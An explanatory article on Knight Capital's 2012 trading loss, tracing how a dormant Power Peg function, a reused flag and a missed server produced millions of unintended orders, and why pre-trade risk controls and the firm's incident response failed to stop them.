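# Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and automated pre-trade risk controls

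## How orders reached US exchanges in 2012, and who checked them

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital Americas LLC, a stock-trading firm in Jersey City, New Jersey, sent millions of unintended orders to US stock markets over about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

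At the time of Knight's loss in 2012, US rules already required brokers to have pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches a trading venue. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010 to make brokers control the risks of sending orders directly to trading venues. Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011 and with the rest from November 2011. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach from July 2011 until the day of the loss.

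The route an order took in 2012 and the small number of people still working along it help explain how one program could do so much damage.

### Brokers, exchanges and prices

Investors cannot send orders to a US stock exchange on their own, because by law only registered broker-dealers can be members. A broker-dealer is a firm registered to trade securities for customers (as a broker) and for itself (as a dealer). Its market access is its ability to send orders directly to an exchange or other trading venue. The firm is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, no matter who entered the order. The SEC stressed this in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release in which it adopted the Market Access Rule.

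An exchange collects orders to buy and sell, and by 2012 computers matched them. Some orders specify a price and wait until someone accepts it, while others trade immediately at the best available price. Hudson River Trading (2010), a trading firm, noted in a letter on market structure that nearly all US stock exchanges rank waiting orders by price and then by time of arrival.

The best bid is the highest price displayed by any waiting buyer, and the best offer is the lowest price displayed by any waiting seller. If the best bid for a stock is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.02, someone who wants to buy immediately pays $20.02, and someone who wants to sell immediately gets $20.00. Exchanges report their best prices to central data networks, which publish the national best bid and offer. The SEC's Rule 611 requires every trading venue to have procedures to prevent trades at prices worse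 than the best automated quotes displayed elsewhere, with some exceptions.

A market maker is a dealer that stands ready every trading day to buy and sell a stock with its own money. If it buys 500 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.02, it earns $10. It also bears the risk that the price moves while it holds the shares.

Trading in any one stock is spread over many places. The SEC estimated in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that registered exchanges handled 63.8 percent of share volume in September 2009, with no single exchange handling more than 19.4 percent. Most of the rest went to electronic networks that worked much like exchanges, to about 32 "dark pools" that kept their orders out of the public price data, and to more than 200 broker-dealers that completed trades in-house. A broker therefore needs an order router, software that decides where to send orders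 and sends them.

### The path of one retail order

When a customer uses her broker's website to order 1,000 shares at the market price, the broker will probably send the order to a market maker that trades away from the exchanges. The SEC reviewed the disclosures of eight brokers with large retail businesses and found that they sent nearly 100 percent of their customers' market orders to such market makers. Most of these brokers either belonged to the same group as a market maker or took payment for the orders, generally a tenth of a cent per share or less, which is at most a dollar for 1,000 shares.

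Suppose the market maker is Knight. Its systems receive the order, and Knight may sell the customer the shares itself. If it does not, the order goes to Knight's router, which the firm called SMARS. The order that reaches the router is called the parent order. The router finds 300 shares offered at one exchange, 500 at a second and 400 at a third, all at $20.02. It sends them smaller orders, called child orders, for 300, 500 and 200 shares.

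The first two child orders produce executions, or completed trades. The third doesn't, because another buyer has already bought the shares. The router still needs 200 shares, so it sends a new child order elsewhere, and it stops when the executions add up to 1,000. Knight's old Power Peg code could no longer use that running count to stop, so it turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders.

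Large investors use the same arrangement over longer periods. A pension fund with a large order can have a broker's algorithm split it into child orders and release them over hours, following a strategy the fund picked. In both cases, the child orders can go out without anyone looking at them first.

### Knight and the Retail Liquidity Program

Knight was one of the largest firms in this business. According to the SEC's order, its trading for itself and its customers made up about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares throughout 2011 and 2012, and SMARS alone accounted for about one percent or more. Market making was Knight's largest line of work, and many of its customers were other brokers passing on their own customers' orders.

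The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) wanted some of those retail orders back. It proposed a Retail Liquidity Program in October 2011, and the SEC approved a 12-month pilot on 3 July 2012 in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012). The program opened on 1 August.

It let trading firms place hidden orders on the exchange at prices at least a tenth of a cent per share better than the best displayed price. The exchange published a flag showing that a stock had such an order and whether it was to buy or sell, but not its price or size. Orders from ordinary investors could trade against the hidden order. If the best displayed offer was $20.02, a hidden order to sell at $20.019 would save the customer in the example one dollar on her 1,000 shares.

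Only orders that originated with a natural person, not a trading algorithm, qualified for the better price, and the program covered only trades at $1 a share or more. An unmatched retail order expired immediately, though the broker could choose to have it checked first against the exchange's ordinary orders, or against those on other markets too.

Some commenters told the SEC that the plan would let hidden orders jump ahead of investors who had openly displayed a price, for a trivial amount. Others feared a two-tier market that shut institutions out of the retail prices. The SEC answered that market makers already filled most retail orders this way off the exchanges, so the program would mostly move existing trades onto an exchange. It made the program permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2019).

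The program thus competed for the kind of orders Knight handled. Knight still wanted its customers to be able to take part, which required new code in SMARS.

### How people left the path of an order

In 1975, when Congress called for a national market system, exchanges with manual trading floors dominated US share trading. Clerks wrote down orders, floor brokers carried them to the place where the stock traded, and traders there agreed on a price.

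Much of this survived into the 1990s. Each NYSE stock had a specialist, a dealer who ran the trading in it. Mondo Visione's *End of the Road or New Beginning for NYSE Specialists* says the specialist held auctions by open outcry at a trading post, and a screen named the Display Book listed orders that had reached him electronically. Those orders no longer went through a clerk and a floor broker, but the specialist still handled them. According to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, all trading on Nasdaq went through competing market makers, and investors often reached a dealer by telephone. Hudson River Trading wrote in its letter that virtually every order in the mid-1990s went through a "privileged intermediary". It had an interest in saying so, since firms like it had taken over much of the intermediaries' business.

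Nasdaq stocks moved to automated trading first. The NYSE followed after a rule change made its floor harder to sustain. Other venues had long had to respect prices that people quoted on a floor, even if those people were slow to honour them. The SEC withdrew that protection in Regulation NMS, a package of market rules adopted in 2005. In October 2006 the NYSE began to let computers trade against its displayed prices without human help, and the conversion ended in mid-2007, according to a first-hand account in Markets Media. Some people continued to work on the floor.

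According to the SEC, the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over roughly the same years, the number of trades per day in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, 22.1 million trades is an average of more than 900 a second.

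Next, some orders stopped going through the broker's own staff. With direct market access, a customer's computer sends orders through the broker's systems to the exchange, and nobody at the broker handles them. With sponsored access, the orders bypass the broker's systems. In some of these arrangements the orders passed through no filter, a practice known as naked access, which the Market Access Rule later ended. The SEC wrote that by 2010 sophisticated institutions were trading "with little or no substantive intermediation by their broker-dealers".

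Futures markets also moved from manual to electronic trading. Traders had once started, communicated and executed orders themselves, according to the *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets. By 2012, about 91.5 percent of trading volume on US futures exchanges was electronic, and an order could go from entry to completed trade with no person in between.

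People still chose the strategy and its settings before trading began, watched the positions that built up, and stepped in when something went wrong. The choice of strategy and settings could matter a great deal. On 6 May 2010 a large seller used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm set its pace by recent trading volume, without regard to price or time. According to the CFTC, it kept selling as prices fell far outside their usual daily range, and major share indices dropped more than five percent within minutes before they recovered.

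### Human hands and preset limits

James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University and a director of the Direct Edge stock exchanges, wrote in *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) that failures like Knight's "would have been caught earlier when every order passed through human hands".

Knight's router, SMARS, kept trading for customers whose orders were already complete. A clerk who received the same small order for the hundredth time would probably have asked why. The slower pace of manual trading would have helped at least as much as the clerk's judgment. SMARS obtained more than four million executions in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, far faster than any trading floor could have worked.

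But people also made mistakes. A clerk could mishear a quantity, write "buy" for "sell" or add a zero, and the next person in the chain had little reason to question a slip that looked plausible. The SEC named both human error and computer malfunction as sources of erroneous orders. The person in the middle was not always a neutral check either, since the SEC had taken enforcement action over anti-competitive behaviour by Nasdaq market makers. Angel makes his remark in passing and does not compare it with the errors of manual trading, so it cannot show that the old markets had fewer errors. He advises firms to have plans ready for containing the damage, rather than a return to manual trading, because sooner or later another such failure will get through.

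It is partly true that, over several decades, preset limits replaced human approval of each order. The CFTC described the older safeguards as relying on human judgment and human speed. But "approval" overstates what floor brokers did, since their job was to execute orders, and noticing an absurd one was incidental.

Order-by-order handling had largely ended before the Market Access Rule, so the rule's automated limits mostly did not replace it. The SEC understood that some brokers applied no pre-trade controls to customers with sponsored access and might not know what those customers were trading. Others accepted a customer's assurance that controls were in place. The SEC calculated that if an algorithm wrongly sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. For orders like these, the rule's limits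 added a check that brokers had not been applying.

The SEC expected that many brokers trading for themselves, or handling customers' orders in the traditional way, already had controls that would largely satisfy its market access rule. Some exchanges also offered their own automatic checks.

Knight had automatic controls in the systems that took in customers' orders, before the orders reached its router. The SEC found that it had no adequate control between the router and the exchanges to stop erroneous child orders. Its main tool for watching risk was a screen that showed positions the firm had already taken on and gave no automatic warning. With a preset limit between the router and the exchanges, Knight would not have had to rely on an employee reading the screen after the trades had happened.

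## The software fault that turned 212 orders into four million trades

Knight's order router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. On 1 August 2012, seven of them handled the new retail orders correctly. The SEC traced the fault to the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders.

### An old function loses its stop

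The function, Power Peg, took in a parent order and sent out child orders to fill it. SMARS ran Power Peg when a yes-or-no flag on the parent order was set to "yes".

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers that sent live orders. Any order that arrived with the flag set would still have started it. The SEC did not explain why Knight left the code there. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an undated online account that draws partly on former insiders, says some of the Power Peg code had become entangled with the rest of SMARS. The account is, by its own admission, told "second- or third-hand".

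Accounts also differ on what Power Peg was for. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, call it a test module that Knight never meant for live trading. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, market makers used it in live trading to hold an order open at a fixed price and renew it after each trade. The SEC endorsed neither description, and the fault works the same way under both.

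When Knight still used Power Peg, separate code counted the shares that the child orders had bought or sold, and Power Peg stopped once the count reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to an earlier point in the SMARS sequence so that another application could use the count. The move disabled the count for Power Peg, and nobody noticed because Knight did not retest Power Peg afterward.

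*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a more damaging account, in which the tests for Power Peg began to fail in 2005 and engineers deleted them because nobody used the function any more. If that is true, Knight discarded a warning. The SEC found only that Knight did not retest Power Peg.

### The loop with and without the share count

The SEC described the fault in words and published no code. The pseudocode below is therefore an illustration, simplified so that every child order is for 100 shares and fills at once. In the version that works, the router counts the filled shares on every pass through the loop:

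```
repeat:
    filled = count_filled_shares(parent)
    if filled >= parent.quantity: stop
    send_child_order(parent, 100)
```

After the change, the same line sits ahead of the loop:

```
filled = count_filled_shares(parent)
repeat:
    if filled >= parent.quantity: stop
    send_child_order(parent, 100)
```

In the second version, the count runs once, before any child order exists, and returns zero. The test for stopping is still there, but it compares the size of the parent order with that zero, which never changes.

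Take an invented parent order to buy 500 shares of a stock that trades at $20. The customer wants $10,000 worth of stock.

| Child orders sent | Shares bought | Count inside the loop | Count ahead of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0: send another | 0: send another |
| 1 | 100 | 100: send another | 0: send another |
| 4 | 400 | 400: send another | 0: send another |
| 5 | 500 | 500: stop | 0: send another |
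| 6 | 600 | (already stopped) | 0: send another |

The working version stops after five child orders, but the broken one keeps sending them. On 1 August, Knight's faulty code averaged about seven executions a second for each parent order (calculated from the SEC's totals). At that rate, the broken version fills the example order in less than a second and keeps buying. After one minute it has bought 42,000 shares for $840,000. After 45 minutes it has bought about 1.9 million shares, which would cost almost $38 million even if the price stayed at $20.

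Another part of Knight's order-handling system registered that the parent orders were full, but it did not send SMARS this information, which was needed to stop the loop.

Brittle Stack's *One missed server and a $460 million trading loss* goes beyond pseudocode with a simulator of all eight servers. It labels every number on screen as an SEC finding or a model assumption, a distinction many retellings do not make.

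### The reused flag

The new SMARS code for the Retail Liquidity Program was meant to replace Power Peg in the same part of the router. Knight also reused Power Peg's flag, so that setting it to "yes" would start the retail code instead.

The SEC found that Knight planned to reuse the flag and intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag could only start the new function. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), a study of flags that switch parts of a program on and off, later described the router update as having "inadvertently repurposed" one, and Bernardi and colleagues also use the word "inadvertently".

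That plan was sound only if the old code was deleted from every server. While any server kept it, the same "yes" had two meanings, depending on which server received the order. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), an imagined classroom discussion of software errors, includes the obvious alternative of adding a new kind of message and leaving the old flag alone. An out-of-date server would then have received a signal with no link to Power Peg.

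*The Knight Capital Disaster* attributes the flag's reuse to a lack of space, because SMARS messages had a fixed number of bits for flags and Knight had used them all. This is plausible for a system built for speed, but the SEC's findings contain no support for it. Even with no spare bits, Knight could have removed Power Peg first, confirmed that it was gone from all eight servers, and only then given the flag its new meaning.

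### The missed server

Knight began installing the new code on Friday, 27 July 2012, on a limited number of servers each day over several days. Releasing software in stages is normally cautious, since a defect in the new code shows up on a few machines before it reaches them all. But the servers run different versions for a while, and someone has to make sure that every server gets the new code.

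A Knight technician did not copy the new code to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work, and nobody reviewed it. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, but the group responsible for SMARS did not.

WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, an early trade-press report, dates the software's installation to the Tuesday before the loss, four days after the work began. *Knightmare* (2014), a widely read retelling, gives 31 July as the date the installation ended and describes the new retail code as thoroughly tested. The SEC gave no end date and made no finding about how well Knight had tested the code, although it worked correctly on the seven servers that had it.

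The most persistent addition is a faulty script. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an employee ran a script that was supposed to log in to each server and install the software. One server was down for maintenance and refused the connection, but the script moved on to the next machine and reported success. The server later came back with the old software. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computer systems keep their data consistent, presents this account as fact. So do Bernardi and colleagues, who write in the same sentence that Knight deployed the software manually.

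The SEC did not mention a script, but its finding does not strictly rule the story out, because a technician who relied on a faulty script would also have failed to copy the code. The most detailed account of the script is unreliable on points that can be checked. It gives SMARS ten servers where the SEC counted eight, and it puts Knight's unwanted positions at $7.65 billion where the SEC's figures add up to $6.65 billion. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, but those findings followed a formal investigation, while the script story comes only from anonymous recollection.

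Whether or not the deployment used a script, nobody compared the eight servers afterwards. Sending a few trial orders instead could easily have missed the faulty server. Princeton CITP's *Wall Street software failure and a relationship to voting* (2013) makes this point about a hypothetical internet election run on eight servers, where a bad upgrade could work for seven-eighths of the voters and silently fail the rest. If each trial order goes to a random server, five orders have about a 51 percent chance of all reaching the seven good servers, and ten orders have about a 26 percent chance. Checking the software version on each server would find the faulty one every time.

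### How the steps combined on 1 August

When the Retail Liquidity Program opened, brokers sent Knight orders from eligible customers, and these orders carried the flag. The flag started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders to trading venues.

Knight received the 212 parent orders behind the loss before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and meant to send them into the opening auctions at the exchanges where the stocks were listed. A separate batch of orders, for trading before the open, had already triggered 97 automated e-mails about an error in SMARS, but staff did not act on them.

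Each of Knight's four steps had been harmless by itself. The leftover code sat on the servers for nine years without sending an order. The disabled share count did no damage for seven of those years because nothing used Power Peg. The reused flag worked as Knight intended on the seven updated servers. The eighth server had the wrong software from the end of July, but the SEC reported no trouble from it until orders with the flag set began to arrive.

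It also follows from the SEC's description that undoing any one step would have prevented the runaway. These are inferences about what the eighth server would have done with a flagged order:

| Change to the history | Likely result on the eighth server |
|---|---|
| Knight deletes Power Peg in 2003 | The flag has no old function to start |
| Knight retests Power Peg in 2005 and repairs the count | Power Peg starts, fills the order and stops |
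| Knight gives the retail code a new flag in 2012 | Power Peg stays idle, and the customer may miss the better price |
| Knight copies the new code to all eight servers | The retail code handles the order correctly |

Every step was necessary, so calling any one of them "the cause" requires some further standard. In the press release accompanying its order, the SEC (2013) identified two "critical technology missteps", the 2005 move and the bad deployment. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post written a few days later, instead calls the missing retest in 2005 the biggest failure and the absence of a second technician in 2012 perhaps the least serious.

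Judged by how much damage each mistake made possible, the broken share count was worse than the missed server. With a working count, the missed server would have sent some orders through an outdated function but still bought the right number of shares, whereas without the count there was no limit. The deployment looks much worse if judged by how easily Knight could have avoided the loss. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the event. A check on orders as they left SMARS could also have caught the loop, even if nobody knew its history.

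### The totals, and what they average out to

In about 45 minutes, the 212 parent orders led to more than four million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

Four million is the number of executions, although the SEC's press release states that the router sent "more than 4 million orders". The number of child orders may differ because one child order may find no seller and produce no executions, while another may trade with several sellers and produce several. The SEC's order gives the number of child orders only as "millions".

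When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had not intended to buy, a net long position spread over 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Together, the two made a gross position of $6.65 billion. The difference between them, $350 million, badly understates how much Knight had at risk, because a loss on the shares it owned would not necessarily bring a matching gain on the shares it had sold.

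The following rates are arithmetic on the SEC's rounded totals. The SEC did not publish them.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executions per second | 4 million ÷ 2,700 seconds | about 1,500 |
| Executions per parent order | 4 million ÷ 212 | about 19,000 |
| Shares per execution | 397 million ÷ 4 million | about 100 |
| Gross position added per minute | $6.65 billion ÷ 45 | about $148 million |

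The SEC called the 212 parent orders small but did not give their sizes. If they averaged 1,000 shares, a generous assumption, customers wanted 212,000 shares in all, and Knight traded nearly 1,900 times as many.

Knight's trading rate probably rose during the 45 minutes, because Knight removed the new code from the seven good servers while trying to fix the problem, which started Power Peg on them too. The rate also varied across stocks. Knight averaged about ten executions a second per stock across the 154 stocks, but *Nanex* (2012), a blog post quoting the market-data firm of that name, reported that several stocks sustained more than 100 trades a second. Those counts cover the whole market, including other firms that reacted to the moving prices. The Register (2012) put Knight's own trading in the electric utility Exelon at up to 40 trades a second.

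The Register's report, published two days after the event, also gave an explanation of the loss that the SEC's figures do not support. It said Knight's software repeatedly bought at the offer price and immediately sold at the lower bid price, losing the difference each time. In Exelon, the difference was 15 cents a share.

Two facts count against the explanation that Knight lost its money on round trips, buying shares and selling them again for 15 cents less. If all 397 million shares had gone into such round trips, Knight would have bought and sold about 198 million shares and lost roughly $30 million, but it lost more than $460 million. Round trips also leave no position, and Knight finished the morning with $6.65 billion in positions. A parent order is either to buy or to sell, so a loop that repeats one order keeps trading in the same direction. Some round trips may still have happened,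 because the 212 orders covered 154 stocks, so some stocks had more than one order, and a few of these could have been on opposite sides. But the SEC attributed the loss to the positions.

### What the trades did to prices

A buyer who takes every share on offer at one price has to pay more for the next. A computer that does this repeatedly can quickly move a stock's price a long way, even when nothing has changed at the company.

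The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of trading during the 45 minutes and contributed to a price move of more than five percent. In 37 of those, about a quarter of the 154 stocks Knight traded by mistake, it accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than ten percent.

Knight's orders contributed to these price moves but were not the only cause, since other traders joined in once they saw the movement. The SEC did not try to isolate Knight's share of each move. It did note that some other investors were harmed and others benefited. Anyone buying a stock that the loop was also buying paid more than they otherwise would have, and anyone selling it received more.

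According to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*, more Berkshire Hathaway shares changed hands in the opening hour than on a typical full day. The article reported 148 affected stocks, while the SEC later counted 154.

Knight's accident let economists measure how much trading alone moves prices. This is normally difficult because investors buy heavily when they expect good news, so it is hard to tell how much of a price rise comes from the buying itself. Knight's trades were not based on any view about the companies. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that stocks in which the firm built up large long positions rose by about four percent during the episode, and stocks in which it built up large short positions fell by about four percent. Prices took a day to return, as one would expect if the orders alone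 had moved them. Knight had therefore bought at temporarily high prices and sold at temporarily low ones.

The four percent average is smaller than the moves in the SEC's 75 stocks because the SEC counted only stocks with large moves. The average better describes the price move in a typical stock where Knight built up a big position.

The gap between bid and offer prices also widened for the affected stocks, making them more expensive to trade. The disturbance reached options, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price. Option dealers often trade the stock to protect their positions, so they are exposed when it becomes hard to trade. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that the bid-offer gap for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third.

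The stocks' prices and bid-ask spreads took about a day to return to normal, but Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that institutions' trading costs stayed significantly higher for more than a week.

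## Why nobody at Knight stopped the orders for 45 minutes

Knight's systems produced a warning an hour and a half before the market opened on 1 August, and senior staff saw unwanted positions building up as soon as trading began. But SMARS kept trading for about 45 minutes while Knight's technicians looked for the fault.

### A timeline of the morning

The SEC recorded only two clock times: 8:01 a.m., when the warnings began, and 9:30, when the market opened. Most of the others come from reports in the following days. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, New York Times, 2012) compares that morning's trading volume with the average of the previous seven days and draws on interviews with unnamed Knight employees. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed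 people familiar with the events. SMB Training's *Knight Falls* is a first-hand account from a trading desk outside Knight.

| Time (a.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system starts sending e-mails about an error, "Power Peg disabled" | SEC |
| 9:30 | The market opens, 97 e-mails after the first warning. Senior staff see a large volume of positions collecting in one account | SEC |
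| 9:32 to 9:33 | NYSE trading volume is 116 percent above its recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| 9:34 | The outside desk starts tweeting that prices and orders make little sense | SMB Training |
| About 9:35 | NYSE floor officials telephone Knight | Slashdot |
| 9:58 | NYSE volume peaks at about six times its recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| By 10:00 | The outside desk hears that Knight is the source | SMB Training |
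| About 10:15 | NYSE volume is close to its recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |

Duncan Niederauer, the NYSE's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. The Journal's time of 9:35 fits his account, though he had reason to present his exchange as alert. People interviewed by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues said some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to managers in the first minutes.

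The end of the episode is harder to time. The SEC's press release placed the faulty orders in the first 45 minutes after the open, which puts the end at about 10:15. Volume fell sharply after 9:58, which suggests that Knight's orders slowed before then, although the volume figures include everyone's trading. The Journal's sources said that the NYSE called Knight several times "before deciding to shut the firm off", so by their account the exchange made the final decision. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders but did not describe how.

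### The e-mails before the open

Some customers had sent Knight retail orders for trading before 9:30. While SMARS handled these orders, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff automatic e-mails, known at Knight as BNET rejects, at an average rate of slightly more than one a minute. The e-mails referred to SMARS and to the disabled Power Peg.

The missed server had caused the messages, so anyone who followed one up might have found the fault before the open. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may not have helped, because a message that Power Peg was disabled could have looked like confirmation that it was safely switched off to anyone who did not remember it. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, and a technician who did remember it might have wondered why any order was calling it.

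The SEC concluded that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss. The engineer John Allspaw disputed this reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013). He argued that 97 messages seem like a lot only to someone who knows what happened next, and asked whether Knight had sent such messages before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC did not report how many other automatic e-mails the same people received. If they received thousands a day, ignoring 97 was ordinary behaviour, and the mistake was sending important error messages through a channel that nobody watched.

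Allspaw's point is weaker for the period after 9:30, when staff were searching for a fault and had dozens of messages in their inboxes with the names of the router and the old function. The SEC found that nobody used these messages.

### The 33 Account and the PMON screen

Knight used a holding account, the 33 Account, for several kinds of positions, including those from executions that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Once the loop had filled a customer's 500-share order, for example, the 501st share had no unfilled part to match. The excess shares therefore went to the 33 Account, where senior staff saw them at the open.

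The account also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell what the new positions were or which system had produced them. If the account had held only unmatched executions, any large balance would have clearly shown that Knight was trading without a customer's order.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account's gross position. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, and at a tenth of that pace in about eight seconds. Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control over orders, so SMARS kept trading after the account passed it.

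The staff who watched these positions relied on PMON, Knight's risk-monitoring screen, which had four weaknesses on 1 August:

- PMON could not stop orders.
- It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure.
- It did not display the limits, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to know the $2 million figure to see that the account had exceeded it.
- It fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports became inaccurate.

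The SEC did not say how far PMON fell behind. At the average pace at which Knight built up positions, a one-minute delay would have hidden about $148 million of them.

The SEC concluded that Knight was slow to grasp how severe the problem was partly because it relied on tools like PMON. That seems right, but PMON's defects cannot explain the whole delay, because senior staff noticed the positions at the open anyway. A better screen would have shown them the size of the problem sooner, but they would still have had to decide what to do.

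Knight already used automatic limits elsewhere. In one trading group, certain strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight also had position limits for some other groups, but these did not count unfilled orders.

### Looking for the fault in live trading

When the NYSE called at about 9:35, Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to find where in their systems the problem was, according to the Journal's sources. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. SMARS ran on eight servers, so "eight sets of software" may be a garbled description of checking each server in turn.

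Knight's public explanations were still vague the next day. Knight Capital Group (2012), the parent company, linked the fault to its installation of trading software and announced that it had removed "this software" from its systems. Readers could easily have concluded that the new code was defective, but it had worked on all seven servers that had it. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, told Bloomberg Television that the fault was an infrastructure problem and "more of a networking problem". His remarks are weak evidence of what the technicians knew, because he may have been simplifying for television and a company facing possible lawsuits has reasons to say little.

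The technicians had an obvious reason to suspect the new code in SMARS, which Knight had just installed for a program that opened that morning. In one of several attempts to fix the problem, they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working. This is called a rollback, a return to the last version of a program that worked.

A rollback works only if the old version is still safe to run. Knight's old version had been safe through 31 July because no order carried the flag that started Power Peg. The rollback restored the old software, but incoming parent orders still carried the flag, so they started Power Peg on the seven servers too. To make the rollback safe, Knight would also have had to clear the flag or stop accepting orders for the retail program.

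The rollback probably also made the fault harder to diagnose. Before it, seven servers were behaving normally and one was not, so comparing their trading would have pointed to the eighth. *The origins of an incident* (McCallum, 2023) suggests that monitoring the volume on each server might have caught the fault. After the rollback, all eight servers could run the loop, so the comparison would have been much less useful.

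McCallum thinks that Knight's team did what any "responsible, reasonable tech team would do", and Allspaw similarly asks whether anyone would find a rollback surprising after a new release. Rolling back was a reasonable remedy to choose, because a fault that appears on the day of a launch usually does come from the new code. Their defence is weaker because Knight tried this remedy while SMARS was connected to the market, so a wrong guess immediately produced more unwanted trades. With SMARS disconnected, the same wrong guess would only have delayed the repair.

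The SEC did not report when the rollback took place or how much it added to the loss. Trading volume climbed until 9:58, which could have happened because the fault spread to more servers or because other traders were increasingly reacting to a fault on one server.

### No instruction to disconnect

On 1 August Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to identify and fix the problem. The SEC concluded that Knight should have told its technicians clearly when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

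The gap came partly from the way Knight reviewed its safeguards. Before the Market Access Rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance, business and technology staff listed the controls they already had and confirmed that these worked as intended. Knight did not consider, then or in later reviews, what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so it had no reason to write down who should shut the router off.

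Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011. It used test data in a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks mistakenly kept using that data to generate live quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Afterwards it restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after an execution and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. These changes dealt only with that system and that error. Knight did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system, and the SEC criticised it for reacting narrowly.

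Allspaw doubts that written procedures would have helped much. He thinks nobody can prescribe a diagnosis in advance, and that people learn to handle an escalating failure through practice and improvisation. He cites research on aircraft carriers, whose crews work safely with few written routines. His argument is persuasive about finding the cause, but deciding to disconnect is simpler because the decision can be based on a number. A firm could require the person watching the 33 Account to have SMARS disconnected if the account holds ten times its limit and nobody can explain the positions within a minute. Staff could follow that rule without knowing anything about Power Peg.

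Staff would still need to practice following such an instruction, because people who have never cut a live system off from the market will hesitate the first time. Someone would also need to know the limit, which PMON did not show.

### Whether a person could have acted in time

SMARS averaged about 1,500 executions a second, so about 3,000 would have gone through even if someone at Knight had needed only two seconds to read a number and press a button. These figures alone do not show that no human could have intervened in time.

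The conclusion is correct if "in time" means before any harm. Only an automatic check could have kept the 33 Account within $2 million. But people had 45 minutes, and the size of the loss depended on how many of those minutes they used. The following estimates spread Knight's final gross position and its $460 million loss evenly over the period:

| Knight disconnects SMARS | Gross position by then | Approximate loss |
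|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds | $25 million | $2 million |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| After 5 minutes, when the NYSE called | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| After 28 minutes, at the peak in volume | $4.1 billion | $286 million |
| After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early figures are probably too high. In the first minute, NYSE volume was only 12 percent above its recent average, far below the peak at 9:58, so Knight's trading seems to have built up gradually. Losses also probably grew faster than positions, because more trading pushed prices further against Knight.

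On this estimate, a disconnection at 9:35 would have cost at most about $51 million. Knight's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 was $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), so a $51 million loss would have been more than a sixth of that quarter's revenue. The actual loss was about nine times as large.

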